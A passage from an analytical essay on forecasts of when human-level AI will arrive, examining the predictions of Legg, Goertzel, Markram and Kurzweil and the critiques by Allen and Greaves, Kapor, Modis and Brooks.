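The middle dates agree to within about a year. They differ because 2028 was the mean of the distribution but the 50% point in the interview, and these two measures are easy to confuse.

The interview and the log-normal differ much more at the outer dates. In the interview, Legg gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2018 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. His log-normal puts each at less than 1%. A log-normal that matched the interview would need a σ of about 0.72, nearly twice as large as his. Both forecasts assume that no catastrophe halts progress, so their conditions don't explain the difference.

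Legg probably had a firm view about the late 2020s and a much vaguer one about the extremes, and got different answers depending on how he asked himself the question. This is common and has little effect on his best guess, but it makes his "90%" much less reliable as a literal probability.

### Shulman's objection

In the first comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, challenged Legg's 90% confidence in the window from 2018 to 2036. He doubted that most people of similar ability and knowledge would cluster their predictions in those years. He argued that to be so confident, Legg needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions.

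Legg answered that hardly anyone shared all three relevant interests: theoretical neuroscience, its use in designing AGI, and the growth of computing. The few such people he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then gave the counterexample of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90% figure.

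"Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He thought that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which was unlikely to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he knew, Legg said not a lot. People had sent him a few papers as examples of good work, and he had found them shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid results came from machine learning and neuroscience.

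Shulman objects to Legg's confidence, not his central date. As a hypothetical example, suppose Legg's own analysis gives a 90% chance that human-level AI arrives within the window, while equally informed people give it 30%. If he thinks they are as likely as he is to be reasoning correctly, he should average the two and say 60%. To stay above 85%, he would have to give their view less than a tenth of the weight.

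Legg had a reason to discount Tenenbaum, and language models have since borne out his preference for machine learning over cognitive science. But in 2009 he was discounting a field because of a handful of papers, which does not justify giving it so little weight. In his 2011 interview, Legg put a fifth of the probability outside 2018 to 2050, which was closer to what Shulman had asked for.

### How his interim predictions turned out

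The first exaFLOPS machine on the public record came about two years later than Legg had predicted. TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by LINPACK score, and its *Highlights* (2022) credits Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.102 exaFLOPS in May 2022. The Japanese machine Fugaku had led the ranking for the previous two years. GfxSpeak's *New Frontier in supercomputing* gives Fugaku's score as 442 petaFLOPS, a little under half of what Legg had predicted.

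Legg may have been closer than the ranking suggests. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that by many accounts China already had two exascale systems, one of which had been running for more than a year, but had not submitted either to the list. Fugaku also scored 2.0 exaFLOPS on HPL-AI, a test that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI work. But Legg had used LINPACK, and on that measure he missed by a factor of about two. His figure for 2030 looks harder to reach. To get from Frontier's speed to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS before 2030, speed would have to double about every 14 months, faster than he had expected for the 2010s. Missing either figure would not weaken his main forecast much, because he had not expected hardware to be the constraint.

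In his other interim prediction, written on 31 December 2011, Legg said he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019, readers who revisited the prediction could point to rudimentary learned versions of each ability but knew of nobody who had tried to combine them all in one system.

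In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, which several readers took as a late confirmation of Legg's prediction. Patel described it as one model that could take in images, video games and even actions. Gato fits the prediction fairly well, except that it had no hearing. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so he was in a position to help make his prediction come true. One reader guessed that a determined team could have built a qualifying system in 2019, when nobody was trying very hard.

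In the 2011 interview, Legg gave a third marker, without a date. Asked for a milestone that would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. He thought that "we'll be getting close" at that point, which is too vague to score as a forecast.

### Still 2028

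Legg has kept to 2028. He told Patel in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by that year, and joked that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports the same odds from an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, where they applied to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected AI with the full range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, three to six years after that. Google DeepMind released the interview on 11 December 2025 as *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

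Each year without AGI rules out part of Legg's original distribution, so repeating the same date changes the forecast. By December 2025, about 43% of the probability in his 2011 log-normal distribution fell in years that had already passed. Rescaling the remainder gives only about a 36% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and moves the median to 2030. Legg's estimate of 50% by 2028 was therefore more optimistic than his old distribution implied at that point. He had explained why to Patel two years earlier, saying that researchers had for the first time a scalable way to build models with some degree of understanding, and that he saw "relatively clear paths forward" on most of the models' shortcomings.

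## Goertzel's roadmaps: human-level AI as an engineering schedule

Kurzweil and Legg estimated when human-level AI would arrive, given what researchers around the world were likely to do. Ben Goertzel thought the date depended mostly on how hard people tried. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the Singularity Summit three years later, he said he had seven years left, although the original ten had assumed a serious effort, and he ended his talk by asking for money and C++ programmers (The New Atlantis, 2009).

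In a 2010 essay on reaching the singularity in ten years, Goertzel argued that because the date depends on effort and funding, people should plan for it instead of predicting it. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody in 1960 could have dated the moon landing from trends in rocketry without asking whether a government would pay for it. But planners can only schedule work they understand. A builder knows roughly how long a bridge takes because other people have built bridges, while Goertzel's schedule depended on a design that nobody had yet shown to work.

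### Several algorithms, one store of knowledge

The design was OpenCog, which is built around the Atomspace, a network in which nodes stand for things or ideas and links stand for relations between them. Several very different algorithms read from this network and write their results back to it. One reasons with uncertain statements, another evolves small programs by keeping and varying the best performers, and a third allocates computing time to the parts of the network that matter most for the current goal. Neural networks can supply sensory information.

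The reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, shows how this works in detail. Suppose a robot believes that 80% of the objects in a cupboard are cups and that 95% of cups hold water. It wants to know how likely an object from the cupboard is to hold water. Write A for being in the cupboard, B for being a cup and C for holding water. The basic deduction rule is

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B)).

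The first term covers the cups, and the second covers everything else in the cupboard. If 10% of all objects are cups and 20% of all objects hold water, the answer is 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.105/0.9, or about 78%. The rule assumes that once the robot knows whether an object is a cup, knowing that it is in the cupboard adds nothing about whether it holds water.

A large network allows far too many deductions of this kind for a computer to try them all. The attention component can narrow the search, and an evolved program may find a pattern that the reasoning component then uses. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy" and expects general intelligence to come from it.

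Cognitive synergy also makes progress hard to check. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a blog post from spring 2026, Goertzel wrote that the big payoff in intelligence comes only when all the parts work together effectively. If he is right, a team that has nearly finished may have little more to show than a team whose design will never work.

### The schedule for 2011 to 2023

The OpenCog roadmap began with virtual agents at the level of a toddler, planned for 2011 to 2012. An artificial scientist and a household robot were to follow in 2017 to 2018, then "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019 to 2021. In the last stage, from 2021 to 2023, the system would improve itself.

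Goertzel said progress depended on funding for a dedicated team. In a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) acknowledged "the profound difficulty of time estimation for a project of this complexity", but thought the work could take a decade or less. They planned to apply one architecture to video games, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and program learning at the same time, so that it would stay general.

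Their paper also shows how far behind schedule the field was. In 2014, two years after the date for toddler-level agents, they described complex AGI designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presented a new version of the system. Its developers had kept the core theories but redesigned the software from the ground up, and were still working on it in the year the original roadmap ended.

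Other groups have since reached some of the milestones by different means. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, describes tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where a program gets no instructions and has to work out the goal itself. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person.

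VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

Household robots have been slower to develop. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) expected humanoid robots that could reliably fetch things and open doors within the year, but not robot butlers.

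| Milestone and planned date | What OpenCog achieved | Nearest achievement by another kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler-level virtual agents, 2011–2012 | Goertzel demonstrated a virtual dog in 2009, but no agent with a toddler's general abilities followed | By September 2026, Astra could explore and master unfamiliar virtual environments |
| Artificial scientist, 2017–2018 | Not achieved | A "robot scientist" tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in 2009, but could do little else; AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, with people directing the work |
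| Household robot, 2017–2018 | Not achieved; Goertzel worked on Sophia, a robot made for social interaction | Robots can do some household tasks, but not general housework |
| "Full-On Human Level AGI", 2019–2021 | Not achieved; *OpenCog Hyperon* was still in progress in 2023 | Disputed; Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived |
| Self-improvement, 2021–2023 | Not achieved | AI helps to develop AI, but no system improves itself without human researchers |

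Goertzel and Yu were right that one architecture could be used in many fields. Large neural networks trained mainly on text now hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems. But those networks have little in common with OpenCog, and their developers did not follow its roadmap.

### A roadmap without dates

Goertzel also helped write a roadmap that set no schedule, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). It grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 and arranges its milestones by stages of child development. One axis of its chart follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, from an infant's control of its body to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and their culture.

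The group placed seven scenarios on this chart. In one, a system learns a wide range of video games, including games its programmers have never seen. In another, it attends a virtual or robotic preschool, where a teacher might ask it where Sam will look for a ball that somebody moved while Sam was out of the room. In the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot knocks at the door of an unfamiliar house, explains itself, finds the kitchen and makes coffee the way the householder likes it. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

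Adams and colleagues declined to specify the order in which a system should acquire its abilities. Researchers who worked on logic wanted to start with language and inference, while those who worked on robots or neural networks often wanted to start with perception and movement. Leaving the order open proved wise, because by 2026 AI could help with research mathematics, well beyond the school lessons on the chart, while robots that could reliably open doors were still only forecast.

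They did suggest a rough measure of progress. A system that performed well on tasks covering half of the listed abilities, in several scenarios, would show very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to human-level AI. They recognised that programmers could cheat by joining many specialised programs together, so they wanted tasks that required learning. The measure also fits poorly with Goertzel's own design, because if intelligence appears only when all the parts work together, OpenCog could score close to zero until shortly before it succeeded.

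### Can a conditional forecast be wrong?

In a 2020 interview, Goertzel attributed the missed dates to a lack of funding. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that he made a new forecast that year of human-level AGI within five to seven years (2025 to 2027) given reasonable funding, and otherwise within five to twenty (2025 to 2040). Critics who consider the funding inadequate therefore cannot call the forecast wrong until 2040.

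The explanation may well be true, and if it is, the missed dates reveal little about the design. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that OpenCog's design is sound. They think that a poorly funded team would miss human-level AGI by 2021 with 95% probability if the design is sound, and with certainty if it is not. After the miss, their belief in the design should be

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%.

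It has hardly moved. For the same reason, Goertzel gets no credit for the forecast, since nobody tested it.

Early milestones are more informative because they should need less money. Suppose the same person thinks a poorly funded team with a sound design had a 60% chance of still lacking toddler-level agents in 2023, and a team with an unsound design had a 95% chance. Missing that milestone lowers their belief that the design is sound from 50% to 39%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but a shortage of money explains a failure to finish much better than it explains a failure to get through the first stage in twelve years.

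The redesign is further evidence against the schedule. OpenCog's developers rebuilt the software for "greater scalability, usability and mathematical elegance" instead of expanding what they had. This suggests that the project lacked more than money, and that the old version was not ready for a larger team or larger computers. Funding in 2011 would probably have been spent first on discovering these problems. Because the developers kept the underlying theory, the redesign counts more against the dates than against the theory.

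Anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive also needs the probability that the condition will hold. If a funded team has an 80% chance of success by some date, an unfunded one has 10%, and the chance of funding is 10%, the overall chance is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

Goertzel was asking for funding in 2009 and still blamed the lack of it in 2020. After several years of this, he had good evidence about how likely the funding was, yet a title like "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" gave audiences the 80% figure without the 17% one.

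### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, ran a scheduled programme that did get its funding. In a July 2009 talk in Oxford, he said his team could build a simulated human brain within ten years and, if they succeeded, would send a hologram to speak at the conference. His Blue Brain Project was already simulating small pieces of rat cortex in biological detail. Goertzel began with a theory of how the parts of a mind work together, whereas Markram hoped the brain's abilities would emerge from a close enough copy of its biology.

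In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and had not simulated a human brain.

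Money was therefore not enough, at least for Markram's approach, although the test was imperfect. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting about the project's direction and management. Markram lost control of it the following year, and his successors concentrated more on brain atlases and shared computing tools, so a defender could say that nobody carried out the original plan. Defenders of almost any ambitious programme could make the same excuse, because other people have a say in how its leaders spend the money. Goertzel would have faced similar pressures with a grant of that size.

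### Did deep learning run out of steam?

In the 2020 interview, Goertzel also claimed that scaling up narrow methods, by training larger neural networks with more data and computing power, would not produce AGI. According to Mind Matters, he expected deep learning to "run out of steam fairly soon" and thought this would lead researchers to AGI designs like his.

Deep learning kept advancing. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that the four main sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four were still working and that progress had been faster than his own numerical forecasts.

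Goertzel's narrower claim, that scaling alone won't reach AGI, is harder to settle. Many academics share it. In a 2025 survey reported by AIMultiple, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Developers have also done more than enlarge their networks. Only the first of Todd's four sources of progress is scaling as most people understood it in 2020.

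The tests of Astra support Goertzel's long-standing argument that memory matters. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software, but 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the testers added this memory with a small piece of software around an existing model, which makes it less likely that AGI needs an entirely new architecture. Goertzel had also asked for systems that can inspect their intermediate reasoning steps. A reader of his 2026 post replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already does this by writing programs, running them and checking the results.

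Goertzel still thinks scaling is failing. In the same post he wrote that ten times as much computing power now roughly doubles benchmark performance. Performance therefore grows as computing power to the power 0.3, because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2. That is expensive, but performance keeps doubling as long as developers can keep multiplying their computing power by ten. To show that the gains from scaling have shrunk, he would need to compare this rate with the earlier one, which the post does not give.

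Even if scaling does stall, researchers may not turn to OpenCog, because Goertzel's ideas would be among many candidates. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading laboratories have no reason to risk a new approach while scaling language models still produces results. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the many alternatives already available, then scale up whichever worked.

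Goertzel's forecast about mathematics has been more successful. In January 2026 he expected AI to contribute that year to long-unsolved problems, possibly including Clay Millennium Prize problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. He did not expect continued scaling of language models to bring AGI. In September, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

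### The birthday and the latest dates

Goertzel's best-known date for human-level AI, 8 December 2026, was a joke. He said he would delay it until his 60th birthday "just to have a great birthday party". His serious answer in 2018 was less than ten years, and 37% of respondents in a conference poll agreed. He reasoned, in remarks quoted by the World Economic Forum, that researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them in different ways. By 2026 his list of components included a new framework intended as an alternative to the standard method of training neural networks, so he may no longer have thought that connecting existing algorithms was enough.

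In 2024, Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reported that Goertzel thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2029 or 2030. Later that year he told TechRadar it would take three to five years. By the spring of 2026 he thought human-level AGI could arrive in twelve to eighteen months, though it "could easily be 36-48 months instead". In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate from the same year, Shapira gave Goertzel's date as 2029, and Goertzel said that progress was close to the path Kurzweil had laid out.

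| When he made the forecast | What he expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A positive singularity in ten years, with a serious effort | 2016 |
| 2009 | Seven years left | 2016 |
| OpenCog roadmap | "Full-On Human Level AGI", given funding | 2019–2021 |
| 2014, with Yu | Roadmap completed in a decade or less | By 2024 |
| 2018 | Human-level AI in less than ten years | By 2028 |
| 2020 | AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding, otherwise five to twenty | 2025–2027, or 2025–2040 |
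| 2024 | 2029 or 2030 most likely, 2027 possible | 2029–2030 |
| January 2026 | Best guess for the breakthrough | 2027–2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Possible in 12 to 18 months, but could easily take 36 to 48 | 2027, or 2029–2030 |

Goertzel's 2006 and 2009 forecasts both pointed to 2016. His dates then moved later with each new forecast, and in 2018 he again allowed up to ten years. Since then, his dates have stayed between 2025 and 2030, except for the unfunded case in his 2020 forecast. His January 2026 forecast also allows for a breakthrough by other teams, so a lack of money for OpenCog would not excuse a missed date.

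## The case that these dates were decades too early

Goertzel blamed his missed dates on a lack of money. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who had funded an institute for brain research since 2003, thought the real obstacle was that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it. He and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, made this case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), published in MIT's magazine Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected people at the end of the century still to be wondering whether it was close. They were disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, but most of their argument concerns the software for a human-level mind, which Kurzweil expected in 2029.

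### Three ways to get the software

Allen and Greaves agreed with Kurzweil that fast hardware is not enough without the right software. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of their case, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), there are three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would take too long.

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding the brain depends on discoveries that come at irregular intervals. Their examples included long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together) and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself). Such discoveries can force researchers to revise what they thought they had settled. Kurzweil's timetable needed brain science to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of that.

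Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would still require understanding how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a map of every neuron doesn't show how each one responds to its neighbours or changes with experience. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, later argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Markram's project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, which supports Allen and Greaves on this point.

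They said less about building intelligence from scratch. They judged this approach by the AI programs of 2011, which worked only within narrow limits. A program that played excellent chess could play nothing else, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the human body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one reader thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence, and suspected that once a program could make the tightrope inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have been able to make such inferences for years, and their developers built them with little help from neuroscience.

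### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's most original idea was the complexity brake, the claim that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They applied this to AI research as well as to the brain.

A simple model shows how such a brake could cancel accelerating returns. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the one before, while every two years better tools double the amount of work researchers can do. Advances then arrive once every two years. If each takes four times as much work as the last, they arrive once every four years. In both cases, understanding grows linearly even though the tools improve exponentially.

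The brake alone doesn't give a date, however. At one advance every two years, human-level AI would take twenty years if it needed ten more advances and two hundred if it needed a hundred. AI Impacts similarly complained that without measures of how fast brain science and AI are progressing, it is hard to tell whether slow progress and a long way to go rule out human-level AI by a particular year. Allen and Greaves gave no such measures, so their argument justified doubt about 2029 much better than confidence in a date after 2100.

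### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer such objections, including the claim that software was "stuck in the mud".

Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and that such laws, like other extrapolations from the past, "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behavior of a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall trend in research is likewise predictable even though individual projects are not. The analogy explains why a trend can be smooth while it lasts, but not why it should continue. Gas molecules obey the same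 physics every day, whereas researchers move on to new problems that may be harder than the old ones.

Kurzweil also thought Allen had confused a single paradigm, such as vacuum tubes, with the longer trend. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which reprints long extracts from both sides, accuses Kurzweil of assuming that people will solve every future problem because they solved earlier ones. The accusation is too harsh about hardware, where Kurzweil had a century of data, but fairer about the understanding of cognition.

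His best evidence on software came from a report to the US president, which described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by roughly 43,000. Software can therefore improve faster than hardware. But programmers in 1988 could already state exactly what that program had to do, and nobody could specify general intelligence that precisely.

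Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn the brain's methods and use them to guide AI. He thus largely conceded Allen and Greaves's point about birds. He also left their complexity brake argument unanswered, because his date still depends on how quickly researchers gain this understanding.

Allen and Greaves had no good answer to the possibility that a rough understanding would be enough. Their bird analogy weakens their case, since an engineer who wants a flying machine rather than a simulated bird can ignore most of the anatomy.

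### How far the genome limits the problem

Allen and Greaves had also argued that evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer. Kurzweil replied that the genome cannot hold enough information to specify so many separate designs.

The arithmetic supports him. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Picking out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. A list giving the target of every connection would therefore need

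37 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits ≈ 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports Kurzweil's estimate that the genome holds 50 million bytes of information after compression, about nine million times less than the brain. Kurzweil concluded that most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He thought the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern recognisers, and that the cerebellum repeats its own patterns billions of times.

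This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit has its own design. But *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warned against using the cerebellum to judge the complexity of the cerebrum, which does most of the thinking.

A year earlier, the biologist P. Z. Myers had objected to the genome argument on different grounds. He and Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain just by reading the genome. But Myers argued that the genome supplies molecules and rules for using them, not a description of a brain, and that how the brain turns out depends on how cells interact as the embryo grows.

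One line of code can draw a detailed map if it calls a large software library that contains most of the necessary instructions. In an embryo, the genome similarly relies on the machinery of the cell and the laws of chemistry, and an engineer without them has to find a substitute. Kurzweil's limit on the information in the genome can therefore be right even if the engineering job is much larger than 50 million bytes suggests.

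### Kapor's bet on experience

Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, had a different reason for betting against 2029. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (which IBM's Watson did in 2011), because both rely on remembered facts. He found it very hard to imagine a machine that could fool a clever judge who asked about being human.

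Kapor argued that people think the way they do partly because they have bodies, senses and emotions. They learn mainly from experience, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. Kurzweil planned to give his machine knowledge by having it read scanned books. Kapor reasoned that if the most human kinds of knowledge aren't in books, the machine would lack exactly what a good judge would ask about.

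He also doubted that information processing captures everything the brain does. Hormones influence emotion, emotion influences thought, and scientists knew very little about how these systems interact. People had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to go out of date too.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, replied that machines would have physical or virtual bodies. He considered the hormonal system far simpler than the network of neurons. He set aside the question of whether a machine would really be conscious, because the Turing test measures only performance. He found Kapor's point about book learning the most compelling and agreed that most experience is not book learning, but he answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people and observing human interactions online.

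He also conceded that a machine would have to invent a human life story and defend it under questioning, which is harder than telling the truth. He therefore thought it would need more than human intelligence to pass.

Kurzweil ended with his usual argument that technological progress is accelerating. This does little to answer Kapor, who doubted that faster computers could supply the missing experience.

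Kapor's argument is weak where it assumes that talking about an experience requires having had it. People who are blind from birth can discuss colours sensibly because they have heard others do so. Language models have learned a great deal of this kind from text, since people write constantly about what things feel like. Tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to physical skill, because nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading about it.

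Another criticism concerns Kurzweil's motives. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) connects his interest in future technology with the early death of his father, whom he hopes to bring back. Wishful thinking might explain Kurzweil's early date, but not Legg's similar one, since Legg feared that human-level AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses growth curves to make forecasts, objected to the exponential itself. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. The standard example is the logistic curve,

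x(t) = M / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t₀)</sup>),

where M is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential M e<sup>k(t − t₀)</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − x/M. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is therefore only 1% below the exponential, and at 13% it is 13% below.

Modis took about 13% of the ceiling as the latest point at which growth can begin to look explosive, the "knee" of the curve. From there, the growing quantity can increase by a factor of only 7.7 (1/0.13) before it reaches the ceiling, which Modis describes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* as about one order of magnitude. Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the knee, but his forecast required a $1,000 computer to become ten million times as powerful as in 2005.

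Kurzweil's succession of paradigms is a general answer to this. A more specific problem is that Modis's calculation takes the position of the knee from Kurzweil, but the apparent knee in an exponential depends on the scale of the chart. Early data also cannot show where the ceiling is, because at 1% of the ceiling the S-curve and the exponential differ by less than the scatter in any historical data on computing.

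Computing has since grown far more than tenfold. The fastest supercomputer of late 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L, ran at about 280 teraFLOPS, and Frontier was nearly 4,000 times as fast in 2022. If supercomputer speed follows an S-curve, it was therefore below 0.03% of its ceiling in 2005.

Modis also pointed to US GDP, whose growth he thought was no longer exponential, and to the intervals between major milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he revisited his milestone forecasts with twenty more years of data. An exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. That result depends on what he counted as a milestone, since someone else might have included the 2012 breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition.

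Modis's S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he allowed that it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That date is only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Modis argues against runaway growth, and even if he is right, human-level AI could still arrive around 2030.

### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007, described seven mistakes in how people forecast AI in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). A version of the essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), begins with a news story that annoyed him. The story appeared to predict that within 10 to 20 years the United States would need only 50,000 grounds and maintenance workers instead of a million. Brooks objected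 that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing this work.

His most influential point was about the difference between performance and competence, which he had already discussed in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). When a person does one thing well, observers can usually guess what else that person can do. Someone who says a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether it is edible. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption without being able to answer any of those questions, so observers who judged it as they would a person greatly overestimated its abilities.

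Brooks also warned about exponentials, but for a different reason from Modis's. He argued that a trend in computing can end long before it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop paying for further improvement. The memory of Apple's iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, doubling about every fifteen months. If it had then doubled every year, a 2017 model would have had about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Engineers could have provided more, but customers had little use for it.

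Another mistake is to treat words such as "learn" as if each described a single ability. They cover many, so a machine that learns one thing may be unable to learn another. People also imagine future AI as a kind of magic with no known limits, which makes claims about it impossible to refute. The last mistake is to expect new technology to spread quickly. Companies and armies keep expensive equipment for decades, and the US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s.

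A current language model can caption the frisbee photograph and answer all the follow-up questions, so that example is out of date. Brooks's warning against judging a machine's general ability by one success still applies to other cases, and it applies equally to judging by one failure. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do advanced mathematics, but a language model that miscounts them might be able to.

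The argument is also weaker against the forecasts for 2025 to 2029 than against press stories about them. Kurzweil and Legg based their dates mainly on trends in computing and on what they expected researchers to learn, not on one impressive program. Brooks's remarks about exponentials are more relevant to their forecasts, but demand for AI computing has grown, unlike demand for memory in music players.

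### Brooks and Marcus after language models

Allen died in 2018, before large language models became widely used. Brooks has kept most of his reasons and applied them to the new systems. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his view that the world is not about to eliminate coding as a job, replace scientists with AI programs, replace human drivers worldwide, or replace physical workers with humanoid robots. Wladawsky-Berger considers four of the seven mistakes particularly relevant to current AI, including confusing performance with competence.

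These claims are about jobs, so great progress in ability does not necessarily refute them. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis jointly to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, which is consistent with Brooks's prediction about scientists. But a system that can help prove such a theorem is hard to describe as performing without competence, at least in mathematics.

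In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) objected to companies that hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work. He argued that skilled hands depend on touch, and that nobody has collected touch data on anything like the scale of the text and images that made other AI systems successful. This is close to Kapor's point about tacit knowledge, which is strongest for manual skills. Brooks returned to the speed of adoption in a 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

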